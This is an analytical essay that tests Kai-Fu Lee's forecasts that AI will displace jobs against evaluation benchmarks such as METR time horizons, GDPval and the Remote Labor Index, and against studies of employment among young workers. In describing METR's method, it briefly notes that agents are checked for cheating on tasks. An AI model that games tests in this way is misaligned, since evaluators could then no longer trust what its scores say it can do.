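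In a hypothetical town, fast-food restaurants employ 100 people at $30,000 a year each, or $3 million in total. Machines replace 90 of them, saving $2.7 million a year before the cost of the machines. If competition forces the restaurants to pass all of this on through lower prices, customers have $2.7 million more to spend on haircuts, repairs and other things. If all of that money eventually goes to wages of $30,000 a year, it supports 90 new jobs, as many as the machines removed. If only half of it does, it supports 45. If the owners keep the savings and neither spend nor invest them, the savings create no new jobs.

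The outcome therefore depends partly on competition, which Atkinson and Lee also disagreed about. Lee expected AI to concentrate enormous profits in a few companies, because the company with the most data builds the best product and so attracts still more data. Atkinson replied that the rate of business profit had barely changed in half a century while productivity had more than doubled, which suggests that competition had passed on most of the gains. Lee's restaurant example supports Atkinson's argument, because outlets that sell food at half the usual price leave their customers with money to spend elsewhere.

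Sixth Tone reported in 2018 that PwC expected automation to displace 26 percent of existing jobs in China over two decades, but expected AI to bring a net gain of about 90 million jobs. This projection doesn't prove Atkinson right, but it shows that a forecaster can expect large gross job losses without expecting mass unemployment.

### Whether there would be time to adapt

Lee told Reese that technology would ultimately create new jobs and "everything will balance out", and that the internet had probably created more jobs than it displaced. But earlier revolutions "took a century or longer", he told IEEE Spectrum, which gave people time to invent new jobs, whereas AI would take about one generation. It would spread faster because much of it needs no new infrastructure. A company can connect to the software over the internet and start using it.

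This is a better argument than the one Atkinson attacked, though Lee sometimes returned to the weaker one. He told Reese that no new category of "super cashiers" appears when cashiers disappear, and he could not say what 150 million new jobs would replace the ones his firm was targeting. Being unable to name future jobs is poor evidence that they will not exist. As Reese pointed out, nobody in 1993 could have named the jobs at eBay or Airbnb.

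Reese also disputed Lee's account of the history. He said that the United States had gone from 5 to 95 percent steam power in 22 years, and that factories had switched from steam to electricity in perhaps seven. Neither change, he said, showed up in unemployment, which had stayed between 5 and 10 percent for 250 years except during the Depression. He gave no sources in the interview, and nobody measured American unemployment systematically for most of that period, so the absence of a jump proves little. But if his dates are roughly right, some past revolutions were faster than Lee said.

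Reese estimated, as a rule of thumb, that half of all jobs disappear every 50 years, or about 1 percent of the original jobs a year. Lee's forecast of 40 percent in 15 years, if employers cut all those jobs, comes to about 2.7 percent a year, nearly three times as fast. Over the 25 years that Lee allowed on *60 Minutes*, the rate falls to 1.6 percent. Lee had told Reese that jobs would balance out if a technological revolution took 25 years, as the internet's had, so by that standard the economy could handle the slower version of his forecast.

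The same arithmetic makes unemployment of 20 to 25 percent look high. If 2.7 percent of jobs disappear each year, unemployment reaches 20 percent only if each lost job leaves someone out of work for an average of about seven and a half years (20 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 7.5). If employers cut only half of the displaceable jobs, as Lee's remarks about unions and regulation suggest they might, the losses over 15 years add up to 20 percent of jobs. Unemployment would then reach 20 percent only if almost none of the lost jobs had been replaced. Lee was right that faster displacement makes adjustment harder, but his figure also depends on extremely slow job creation, for which he offered little evidence.

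Lee came to expect slow job creation. Parsons (2021) reports in *Twenty Years From Now* that Lee told an audience at the Computer History Museum that unemployment would take 20 to 25 years to level off, and that many more interesting jobs would take 30 to 40 years to appear. Lee also repeated a worry from his 2018 IEEE Spectrum interview that many workers would retrain only for AI to displace them again.

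### What he assumed about the technology

Lee predicted that AI would take more than 40 percent of jobs even though he thought it could handle only one domain at a time. A deep learning system needed a huge amount of data from a single field and a goal that a computer could measure, such as the lowest default rate on loans. A system trained to approve loans could not also negotiate a trade agreement or comfort a patient. So his lists of threatened jobs are full of repetitive work, from telemarketing to inspecting products on an assembly line.

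McAfee thought that this assumption undermined the job forecast. If AI consists of many narrow tools, he argued, it is more likely to help skilled people than to replace them. For example, an accountant would use AI tools to do a customer's taxes, because no single system could do the whole job. He also expected AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A self-driving car that misreads a scene could turn onto a railway line, which is far worse than a bad film recommendation. Lee could answer that AI can disrupt an industry without being able to do a whole job, if a business no longer needs that job done.

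Lee also assumed that no second breakthrough on the scale of deep learning would arrive in time to affect his forecast. He wrote in his Edge essay that there had been one such breakthrough in about sixty years of AI research, and that "you cannot predict further advancements". He was forecasting how companies would apply existing methods. When Reese suggested that fully applying them might take 10 or 15 years even if all research stopped that day, Lee agreed completely. Most of his forecasts have a similar time frame.

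Lee expected strategy and creativity to remain human. AI "cannot invent something new", he said at Columbia, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it could not invent a drug or a style of painting. In his newspaper column, he wrote that planning and reasoning across several fields would protect people such as trial lawyers. Reese asked him about a famous move by AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten the best human Go players. Its human opponent had reportedly called the move divine, but Lee did not consider it creative, because people had set the program's goal and it had searched for moves within an artificial game. By creativity he meant something like the next Picasso or a new theory in physics. Others were less sure that art was safe. Quartz's *When machines control all the world’s finances and run factory floors* noted in May 2017 that Google and Sony were already working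 on AI that could sketch and compose music.

Finally, he put human-level AI far in the future. On *60 Minutes* he said that artificial general intelligence, AI that can think across fields as people do, would not arrive "within the next 30 years, and possibly never". In his book, as quoted by AI and Faith, he wrote "many decades, if not centuries". His reasons were only partly technical. He told Pelley that he believed in "the sanctity of our soul" and saw no way to explain love and compassion as computation.

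If Lee had judged the existing methods correctly, these assumptions made 40 percent roughly a minimum for the share of jobs machines would be able to do. AI that worked across many fields, or a new method as important as deep learning, would let machines do more jobs than he had counted. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations at the time that the premise that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming "may very well be wrong".

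## 2022 to 2026: why Lee says AI moved faster than he predicted

Lee's premise that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming held for about four years. The language models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, overturned much of what he had assumed in 2019. He talked about his surprise in a February 2024 conversation that The Economic Club of New York (2024) transcribed.

### What became of his assumptions

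In 2018 Lee thought AI could work in only one field at a time, because each system needed its own data. He told the club that this problem had "plagued" AI until language models solved it. Developers train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, since the actual next word shows whether each guess was right. The same model trains on contracts, chemistry textbooks and customer complaints, so it learns something about all of them. Lee added that a model has too little room to memorise everything and so has to learn general patterns.

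His related assumption, that AI needs a goal a computer can measure, has held up better. After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat what worked. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to use when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction.

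Lee had also expected progress to come from applying existing methods. He told the club that he "didn't see it coming this fast". He had thought AI needed "five or six more huge breakthroughs" before a machine could acquire general intelligence by predicting words. He guessed that 99 percent of the AI community was equally surprised. He defended his 2021 book *AI 2041*, saying it had described what generative AI would do and had only got the timing wrong.

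Language models may not have been a second breakthrough. In 2017, two years before Lee appeared on *60 Minutes*, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that most of these models use. Lee had written that nobody can predict future inventions, but this invention already existed. He and most others underestimated how much it would improve with more text and computing power.

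He has also changed his mind about human-level AI, at least in part. In 2019 he estimated that it was at least 30 years away. In February 2024 he told the club that the best AI system was at "roughly IQ 300", though he admitted this was "not IQ exactly". In 2025 he defined general intelligence as "AI doing 90% of tasks better than 90% of humans", according to *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*. A machine could meet that definition without love or compassion, which he had earlier treated as part of the problem of building human-level AI. He has not changed his mind about those qualities, and Ma reports that in 2024 he still said people have souls and machines never will.

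### Strategy moves onto the list

Lee reversed himself most clearly on strategy. In 2017 and 2018 he expected planning, creativity and reasoning across several fields to protect workers from AI. In December 2026 analytical work, brainstorming and strategy came first in Ganglani's list of the work Lee considers most at risk. The trial lawyers he once thought safe do a lot of analysis and strategy. They may still be fairly safe by his current standards, but now because they also persuade juries and win clients' trust.

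Lee has changed his view of creative work less than the word "brainstorming" suggests. His standard for real creativity was the next Picasso or a new theory in physics in 2018, and the iPhone in August 2026. Very few jobs consist of work like that. Most people who are paid to be creative write advertisements, draw illustrations or design packaging, and his old forecasts did not make clear whether those jobs were safe from AI.

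By 2024 he plainly thought that many of them were not. He told the Economic Club that a Chinese games company had cut its staff from 1,300 to 800, or by 38 percent, in one month by using AI to generate all its images. "They replaced the graphic artists," he said. Lee did not name the company, so the story is hard to check, and he told it to encourage executives to adopt AI.

### The jobs he named in 2019

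Lee's best-known examples in 2019 were mostly manual and service jobs. Reisinger reported that Lee expected professional drivers to be the most affected. TheBlaze quoted him saying that jobs that seem "a little bit complex, chef, waiter" would also become automated. Machines have taken over little of this work so far.

Automation has gone furthest in driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said it gave about 15 million rides in 2025, roughly triple the 2024 total. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week for 50 weeks a year, Waymo's cars did the work of about 3,000 drivers in 2025, and Baidu's were doing the work of about 2,500 that October. By comparison, the United States alone has more than two million heavy-truck drivers.

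Those numbers are small, but they could grow quickly. If Waymo kept tripling its rides, it would be doing the work of about 240,000 drivers by 2029. It would need new cities, permits and many more cars to keep up that pace. Still, the low figure for 2025 doesn't rule out a large one by 2034.

Restaurants and shops have produced more failures. Zume, a Californian company that used robots to make pizza, raised more than $400 million and shut down in 2023. The salad chain Sweetgreen had automated kitchen lines in only about 20 of its roughly 260 restaurants when it agreed in late 2025 to sell the business that makes them. Amazon opened the first of its cashierless Go shops to the public in 2018 and announced in January 2026 that it would close the chain. None of these companies came close to the price cuts Lee had expected from automation.

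Lee attributes the lag to a shortage of data. He told the Economic Club that language models could learn from text people had written over thousands of years, but that no comparable record exists of what it is like to touch and move things. He expects robots to collect one by moving around and taking measurements, much as Google's camera cars did for its maps. When asked about the next innovation, he said "We don't know how to do it" about AI with a physical body.

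### How the risk moved to office work

In 2018 Lee already considered routine white-collar jobs more vulnerable than blue-collar ones, because robotics is difficult. According to Oleck, he said on *60 Minutes* that AI would replace repetitive jobs in "a lot of white-collar work" too. By 2021 his firm was investing in companies that automate such work. The Computer History Museum gives the example of UiPath, which was working out how to replace 40 to 70 percent of entry-level jobs in areas such as accounting and human resources.

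Language models extended the risk to office work that is not repetitive. The best-known early estimate comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Like Frey and Osborne, they started from the tasks in the O\*NET database, but they assessed individual tasks rather than whole occupations. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without loss of quality.

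Human raters and GPT-4 each sorted the tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take by itself, only with additional software built around it, or not at all. For their main measure, Eloundou and colleagues counted the first kind of task fully and the second kind as half. For example, suppose a hypothetical payroll clerk has ten equally important tasks. If a chatbot alone could halve the time for three of them, and a chatbot connected to the payroll system could do so for another four, the clerk's exposure is (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 50 percent.

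"GPTs are GPTs" found that about 80 percent of American workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed to large language models, and about 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas Frey and Osborne had found that the risk of automation fell as pay rose. Short-order cooks had no exposed tasks, although chefs were among Lee's examples in 2019.

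None of these figures estimates how many jobs AI could displace, since a clerk who does half of the work in half the usual time saves only a quarter of the week. But the study predates agents that work well. An agent is much like the "additional software" that Eloundou and colleagues had to imagine, so counting tasks that need such software as half probably understates what AI can do now.

Lee's February 2024 list fits this pattern. He told the Economic Club that AI would first take over routine work in human resources, legal, finance and back-office departments, even though "each task is a little bit different". In 2018 that variety would have been a reason to think a job was safe. He also listed customer service and the early stages of sales, before the seller needs a relationship with the buyer. But he said language models sometimes make things up, so for the time being a person had to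 remain the author and check the facts.

The move towards office work complicates Lee's claim about the whole world, because language models can do little of a small farmer's or street trader's work. Lee told Bloomberg that AI agents might change employment more in the United States than in places such as China, according to Traders Union's *Kai-Fu Lee warns U.S. workforce about AI agent impact*. Progress in language models is therefore a better reason to raise a forecast for the United States than one for the world, unless robots catch up.

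### "Uncannily accurate", then too low

Lee made several forecasts between the *60 Minutes* interview and the one shown in Macau, and he dated them in different ways.

| When | What he forecast | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Displacement of blue-collar and white-collar jobs reaches its peak | 5 to 15 years, so 2026 to 2036 |
| February 2024 | Measurable job losses begin | 2024 |
| March 2024 | His 2017 forecast of half of all jobs still holds | 2027 |
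| 2025 | Agents become the fundamental unit of work | 2026 |
| December 2026 | AI displaces more than 40 percent of jobs | No new date; 2034 in the original |

Lee's March 2024 forecast is the hardest to reconcile with his latest one. Alyson Shontell, *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, reminded Lee that the deadline for his 2017 forecast was three years away and asked whether he stood by it. He called it "uncannily accurate" and said that since generative AI arrived, everybody believed "that is the correct pace."

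The two percentages are consistent, since anyone who expects AI to displace half of all jobs by 2027 has to think that 40 percent by 2034 is too low. But Lee's statements about how fast AI is moving conflict. In March 2024 he said AI was on schedule, and in December 2026 he said it was ahead of his prediction. A month before he told Shontell that his forecast was accurate, he had told the Economic Club that AI was moving faster than he expected.

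He may have had different forecasts in mind, since Shontell asked about the one from 2017 and Ganglani's article is about the one from 2019. AI could be on schedule for the first and ahead of schedule for the second. He may instead have been using different definitions. His 2019 forecast was about jobs that machines could do, and he may have meant the same in 2024, though his 2017 forecast said AI would "replace" people. Or he may have been speaking loosely, as he often did between 2017 and 2019, when his deadlines ranged from 10 to 30 years. His published remarks are consistent with all three explanations.

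If Lee's forecast for 2027 meant jobs that people will actually have lost, employers would have to replace about half of the world's workers by the end of next year, which is not going to happen. The forecast is more plausible if he meant jobs that machines could technically do, but that is harder to check.

His forecasts about agents have also changed. In February 2024 he named agents as one of the two big themes of that year, but he did not expect them to become powerful yet because other companies would resist them, an obstacle that does not depend on how capable the agents are. A flower shop would lose its hold on customers if their agents chose the flowers, and Amazon would become little more than a warehouse.

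In 2025 Lee told the TED AI conference in San Francisco, by video link from China, that 2026 would be the year of agents. Alastair Goldfisher, a journalist who wrote about the talk, said other investors had made the same prediction about 2025. The interviewer, Steven Levy, teased Lee about another old forecast. Lee had once told him that computers would transcribe speech as well as people within five years, and he repeated the forecast five years later, before it eventually came true.

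### How METR measures the speed

Lee did not publish a year-by-year forecast of AI's abilities, so nobody can calculate exactly how far AI has exceeded his expectations. The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

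METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, of the same family as the one Frey and Osborne used, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human working time. In a simplified form, the curve is

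P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like repairing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault.

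In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is slightly slower, at 4.75 doublings or one every 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

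*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these numbers depend on METR's choices, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours, for example, could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

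The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. All three estimates imply very fast progress, but the differences between them are too small to show whether it is speeding up.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that doublings of the time horizon do not all represent equal progress. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked. For longer tasks, the relationship between length and difficulty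 was close to what METR assumes, so this is a weak objection to the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

### What a time horizon leaves out

An employer usually needs work to succeed more than half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and, for simplicity, b in the formula is 1. The model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to 6.75 hours (27 ÷ 4), but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes (27 hours ÷ 99). METR publishes horizons for 80 percent reliability but not for 99 percent, because measuring those would take many more tasks, most of them very short. How much unreliability matters depends on the job. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a payroll clerk's mistake may go unnoticed until someone receives the wrong pay.

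METR warns that a horizon of 8 hours would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The people it hires approach each task like a new employee or freelancer, without an experienced employee's background knowledge. The tasks come mostly from technical fields and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no computer can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

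METR's latest round of tests included work that calls for judgement. In one test, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates the newer models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

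Strategy and brainstorming, both on Lee's list, are more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, because they have no answer key and an idea's value may take months to become clear. So the evidence of rapid progress is strongest for technical work and weakest for some of the work that Lee now considers most at risk. That could change quickly, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends for tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

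### Agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give its agents tasks from their real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23 percent without help in March and 46 percent in October.

The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents, so it does not show that agents could replace nearly half of the researchers. Researchers presumably keep some work because they doubt that an agent could do it. As agents improve, researchers may also hand over harder tasks, in which case the rise from 23 to 46 percent would understate the progress.

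Success rates also varied widely around the average. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a new model learns, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". One researcher's job can include both kinds of task, so an agent that does only the first well changes the job without making it displaceable.

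A model with a 27-hour time horizon should also complete most three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the tasks of about that length. OpenAI found that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more checkable. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the gap. It may partly exist because a colleague's request depends on earlier conversations and unwritten habits, which METR deliberately keeps out of its tasks.

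Cost is another limit. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. That could be good value for an AI company whose researchers each direct many agents at once, but it is several times what most office workers cost. Skilled work with agents can therefore be expensive, but simple office tasks should need far less computing, so the figure can't be used to estimate the cost of replacing a clerk.

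### Tests on paid work

Two tests from 2025 used tasks closer to the work that customers pay for, and their results were very different. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Freelancers had spent nearly 29 hours on each project on average. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

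OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 these graders judged the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert on just under half the tasks. Three months later OpenAI reported a score of 71 percent for GPT-5.2.

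The GDPval tasks were shorter, averaging about seven hours, and mostly required documents, spreadsheets and slides. Many of the freelance projects required videos, 3D models or working games, where a single corrupted file could ruin the delivery. The judges also answered different questions. A model can write better reports than an expert on most tasks and still make an error on some of the others that would lose the client.

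Agents have improved so much since 2025 that neither score fairly measures what they can do today, but the tests still have the same limits. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects in which a freelancer has to talk to the client or work in a team. GDPval gives the model a complete brief and, in its original form, one attempt. A financial analyst may spend much of the week finding out what the client wants and persuading another department to send missing figures.

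## 2023 to 2026: what has happened to employment so far

US employment figures show weak hiring but no mass job losses. In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent and 6.9 million people were out of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The rate was about 3.6 percent in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Over those four years the share of adults with a job fell from about 60 percent to 59.3 percent, which an ageing population could explain without AI.

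Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs. But a change of 6,000 is far smaller than the survey's margin of error, and Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports little or no change in any major industry, including those that mostly employ office workers.

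Many people can lose their jobs without much change in national totals, because American employers lay off or discharge roughly 20 million people in an ordinary year and most of them find other work. Lee's 2019 forecast, read as a forecast of lost jobs, comes to about 2.7 percent of jobs a year, or 4.5 million of the country's 166 million. Unemployment might barely change if employers created new jobs quickly. Researchers therefore look at the occupations where AI can do the most.

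Nearly all of this research covers rich countries. Lee's forecast was about the whole world, and the United States has only about 5 percent of the world's workers. In much of the rest of the world, unemployment rates would be a poor test of the forecast, because people without savings or benefits take whatever informal work they can find.

### Studies that found little change

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 percent of the workforce and nurses rose from 5 to 7 percent, the mix would have shifted by 2 percentage points. The Lab's researchers expected a shift away from the occupations most at risk if AI were automating jobs at scale. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the mix was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Particle.news'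 *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that the Lab still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the most exposed sectors in data through March 2026. The occupational mix is a coarse measure, because it stays the same if a firm hires an experienced clerk instead of a beginner.

A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), has better information about who uses AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If pay rose by 5 percent for both chatbot users and other workers, the estimated effect is zero, even if the users earned more all along.

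The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero for individual workers and whole workplaces. An abstract under the study's earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after chatbots arrived. The finding held for heavy users, early-career jobs and workplaces that had invested substantially in AI. A likely reason, according to the 2025 abstract reposted by Slashdot, is that chatbots saved workers only 3 percent of their time on average, and little of the gain reached their pay.

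The main weakness is that the Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents could do little useful work. The comparison could also miss an effect that users and non-users share. For instance, employers without chatbots might have hired fewer people because they expected to need fewer soon.

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They found no detectable effect on employment, but they estimated a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily. The decline was largest among the lowest earners and not significant among top earners. This pattern makes AI a less convincing cause, because low-paid workers had won unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, and their pay growth was likely to slow anyway.

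PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) is more optimistic. It draws on company accounts and more than a billion job advertisements from 27 countries and territories. In the accounts, headcount grew by 52 percent from 2018 to 2025 at firms in the industries most exposed to AI and by 36 percent at firms in the least exposed. PwC suggests that AI may be "a job expander".

The headcount figures cover about 52,000 firms that had at least $50 million in annual turnover and were still in business at the end of the period. PwC acknowledges that this creates survivorship bias. This matters especially for Lee's forecast because he expected AI-based businesses to drive older ones out of the market. If that happened, PwC's figures would include the jobs added by the successful firms but omit those lost at the firms that failed.

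PwC found that job advertisements for people with up to two years' experience have stopped growing in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, but have kept growing in the rest. This result covers only Canada, Singapore, Britain and the United States, and about 73 percent of the advertisements are American.

PwC also reports that exposed entry-level roles in the United States that had begun to require senior skills, such as leadership, grew by 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while the others shrank by 10 percent. It advises young workers to develop such skills quickly. But PwC counted a skill as new to an occupation if it appeared more than ten times in 2025 and at most five times in 2019. An occupation with more advertisements will pass that test more easily, so growth could partly explain why some roles appear to require new skills.

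### Young workers in exposed occupations

Researchers have found the largest effects among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers. They used the task ratings from "GPTs are GPTs" to rank occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups.

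Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this shortfall was 15 percent.

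Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers, and no evidence of widespread displacement. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in the sample, and about 57 percent of these workers were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. So even if AI caused the entire gap, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample (0.57 × 0.21 × 0.10).

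Most of these jobs are missing because employers hired fewer beginners. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed group as in the least exposed one. Few of these young people were displaced in the strict sense, since they never had the jobs, so their difficulty would not show up in a count of layoffs.

Employment trends also differed by how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Where people mostly use AI as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that language models have learned the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, while experienced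 workers know things that nobody has written down.

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison in a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers in 2024 was 2 percentage points, compared with 13 in the ADP records. The 2-point gap could have been due to chance. Results from the two sources were close for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly for education, health and public administration.

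Other government data support the larger effect. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used Census Bureau records that link workers to employers to compare industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped almost immediately. This casts a little doubt on AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, though some may have held off hiring while they waited to see what it could do.

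Unemployed people in exposed occupations also seem to have more trouble finding work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in these occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they were losing jobs faster. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, likewise found that job-finding rates had fallen more among exposed workers. In January, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas instead attributed the lower employment of young workers mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from college. They found only a slight effect on total unemployment.

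Experienced workers may be making it harder for beginners to find jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed for May 2026, when advertisements for entry-level jobs were down 7.5 percent from a year earlier and those for senior jobs were up 14.7 percent. People with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs, at 30 percent.

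### Comparing workers at the same firm

The 19 percent figure compares whole groups of occupations, so it mixes AI's effect with other differences between jobs such as customer service and nursing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared exposed and unexposed workers at the same employer to remove some of those differences.

Suppose a bank employs 100 young people to answer customers' emails, which is work highly exposed to AI, and 100 to guard its branches, which is not. Interest rates rise, the bank lends less, and it cuts staff throughout the company. Three years later it has 72 young email staff and 90 young guards. The 10 percent fall among the guards is an estimate of the effect of the company-wide cuts. The number of email staff fell a further 20 percent, because 72 / 90 = 0.80.

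A statistical model can do this for thousands of firms at once. In a simplified form it is

employment = A × B × C

where A is the usual number of young workers in an exposure group at a firm, B is the change that affects all of the firm's groups in a given month, and C is the change that an exposure group shares across all firms. For the bank's email staff, A is 100, B is 0.90 and C is 0.80. Researchers are interested in C. They check whether it was already falling before November 2022, which would suggest another cause, and whether it also fell for older workers, who have the same employers.

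Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare each firm before and after it adopted AI, which would have been ideal, because ADP removes the firms' names from its data. They instead used the release of ChatGPT as the dividing date for every firm. As a partial substitute for the missing comparison, they compared states. Employment among the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most.

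The within-firm results have become less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues led their November 2025 version with these results, reporting a 16 percent relative decline. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on technical choices. The 19 percent figure does not depend on such choices, but it does less to rule out other causes.

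Within-firm comparisons can detect only changes in the mix of staff inside a firm, such as one-to-one replacement. They can't detect the industry-level disruption that Lee thought earlier studies had missed. If an AI-based lender takes a bank's customers and the bank dismisses a third of its staff in every role, the model counts the whole loss in B and none in C.

### Other possible causes

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which leads firms to invest and hire less. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) offers this explanation. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for sensitivity to rates, the gap between the most and least exposed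 young workers hardly changed. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020, so it may not capture how the latest increases affected office work. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment.

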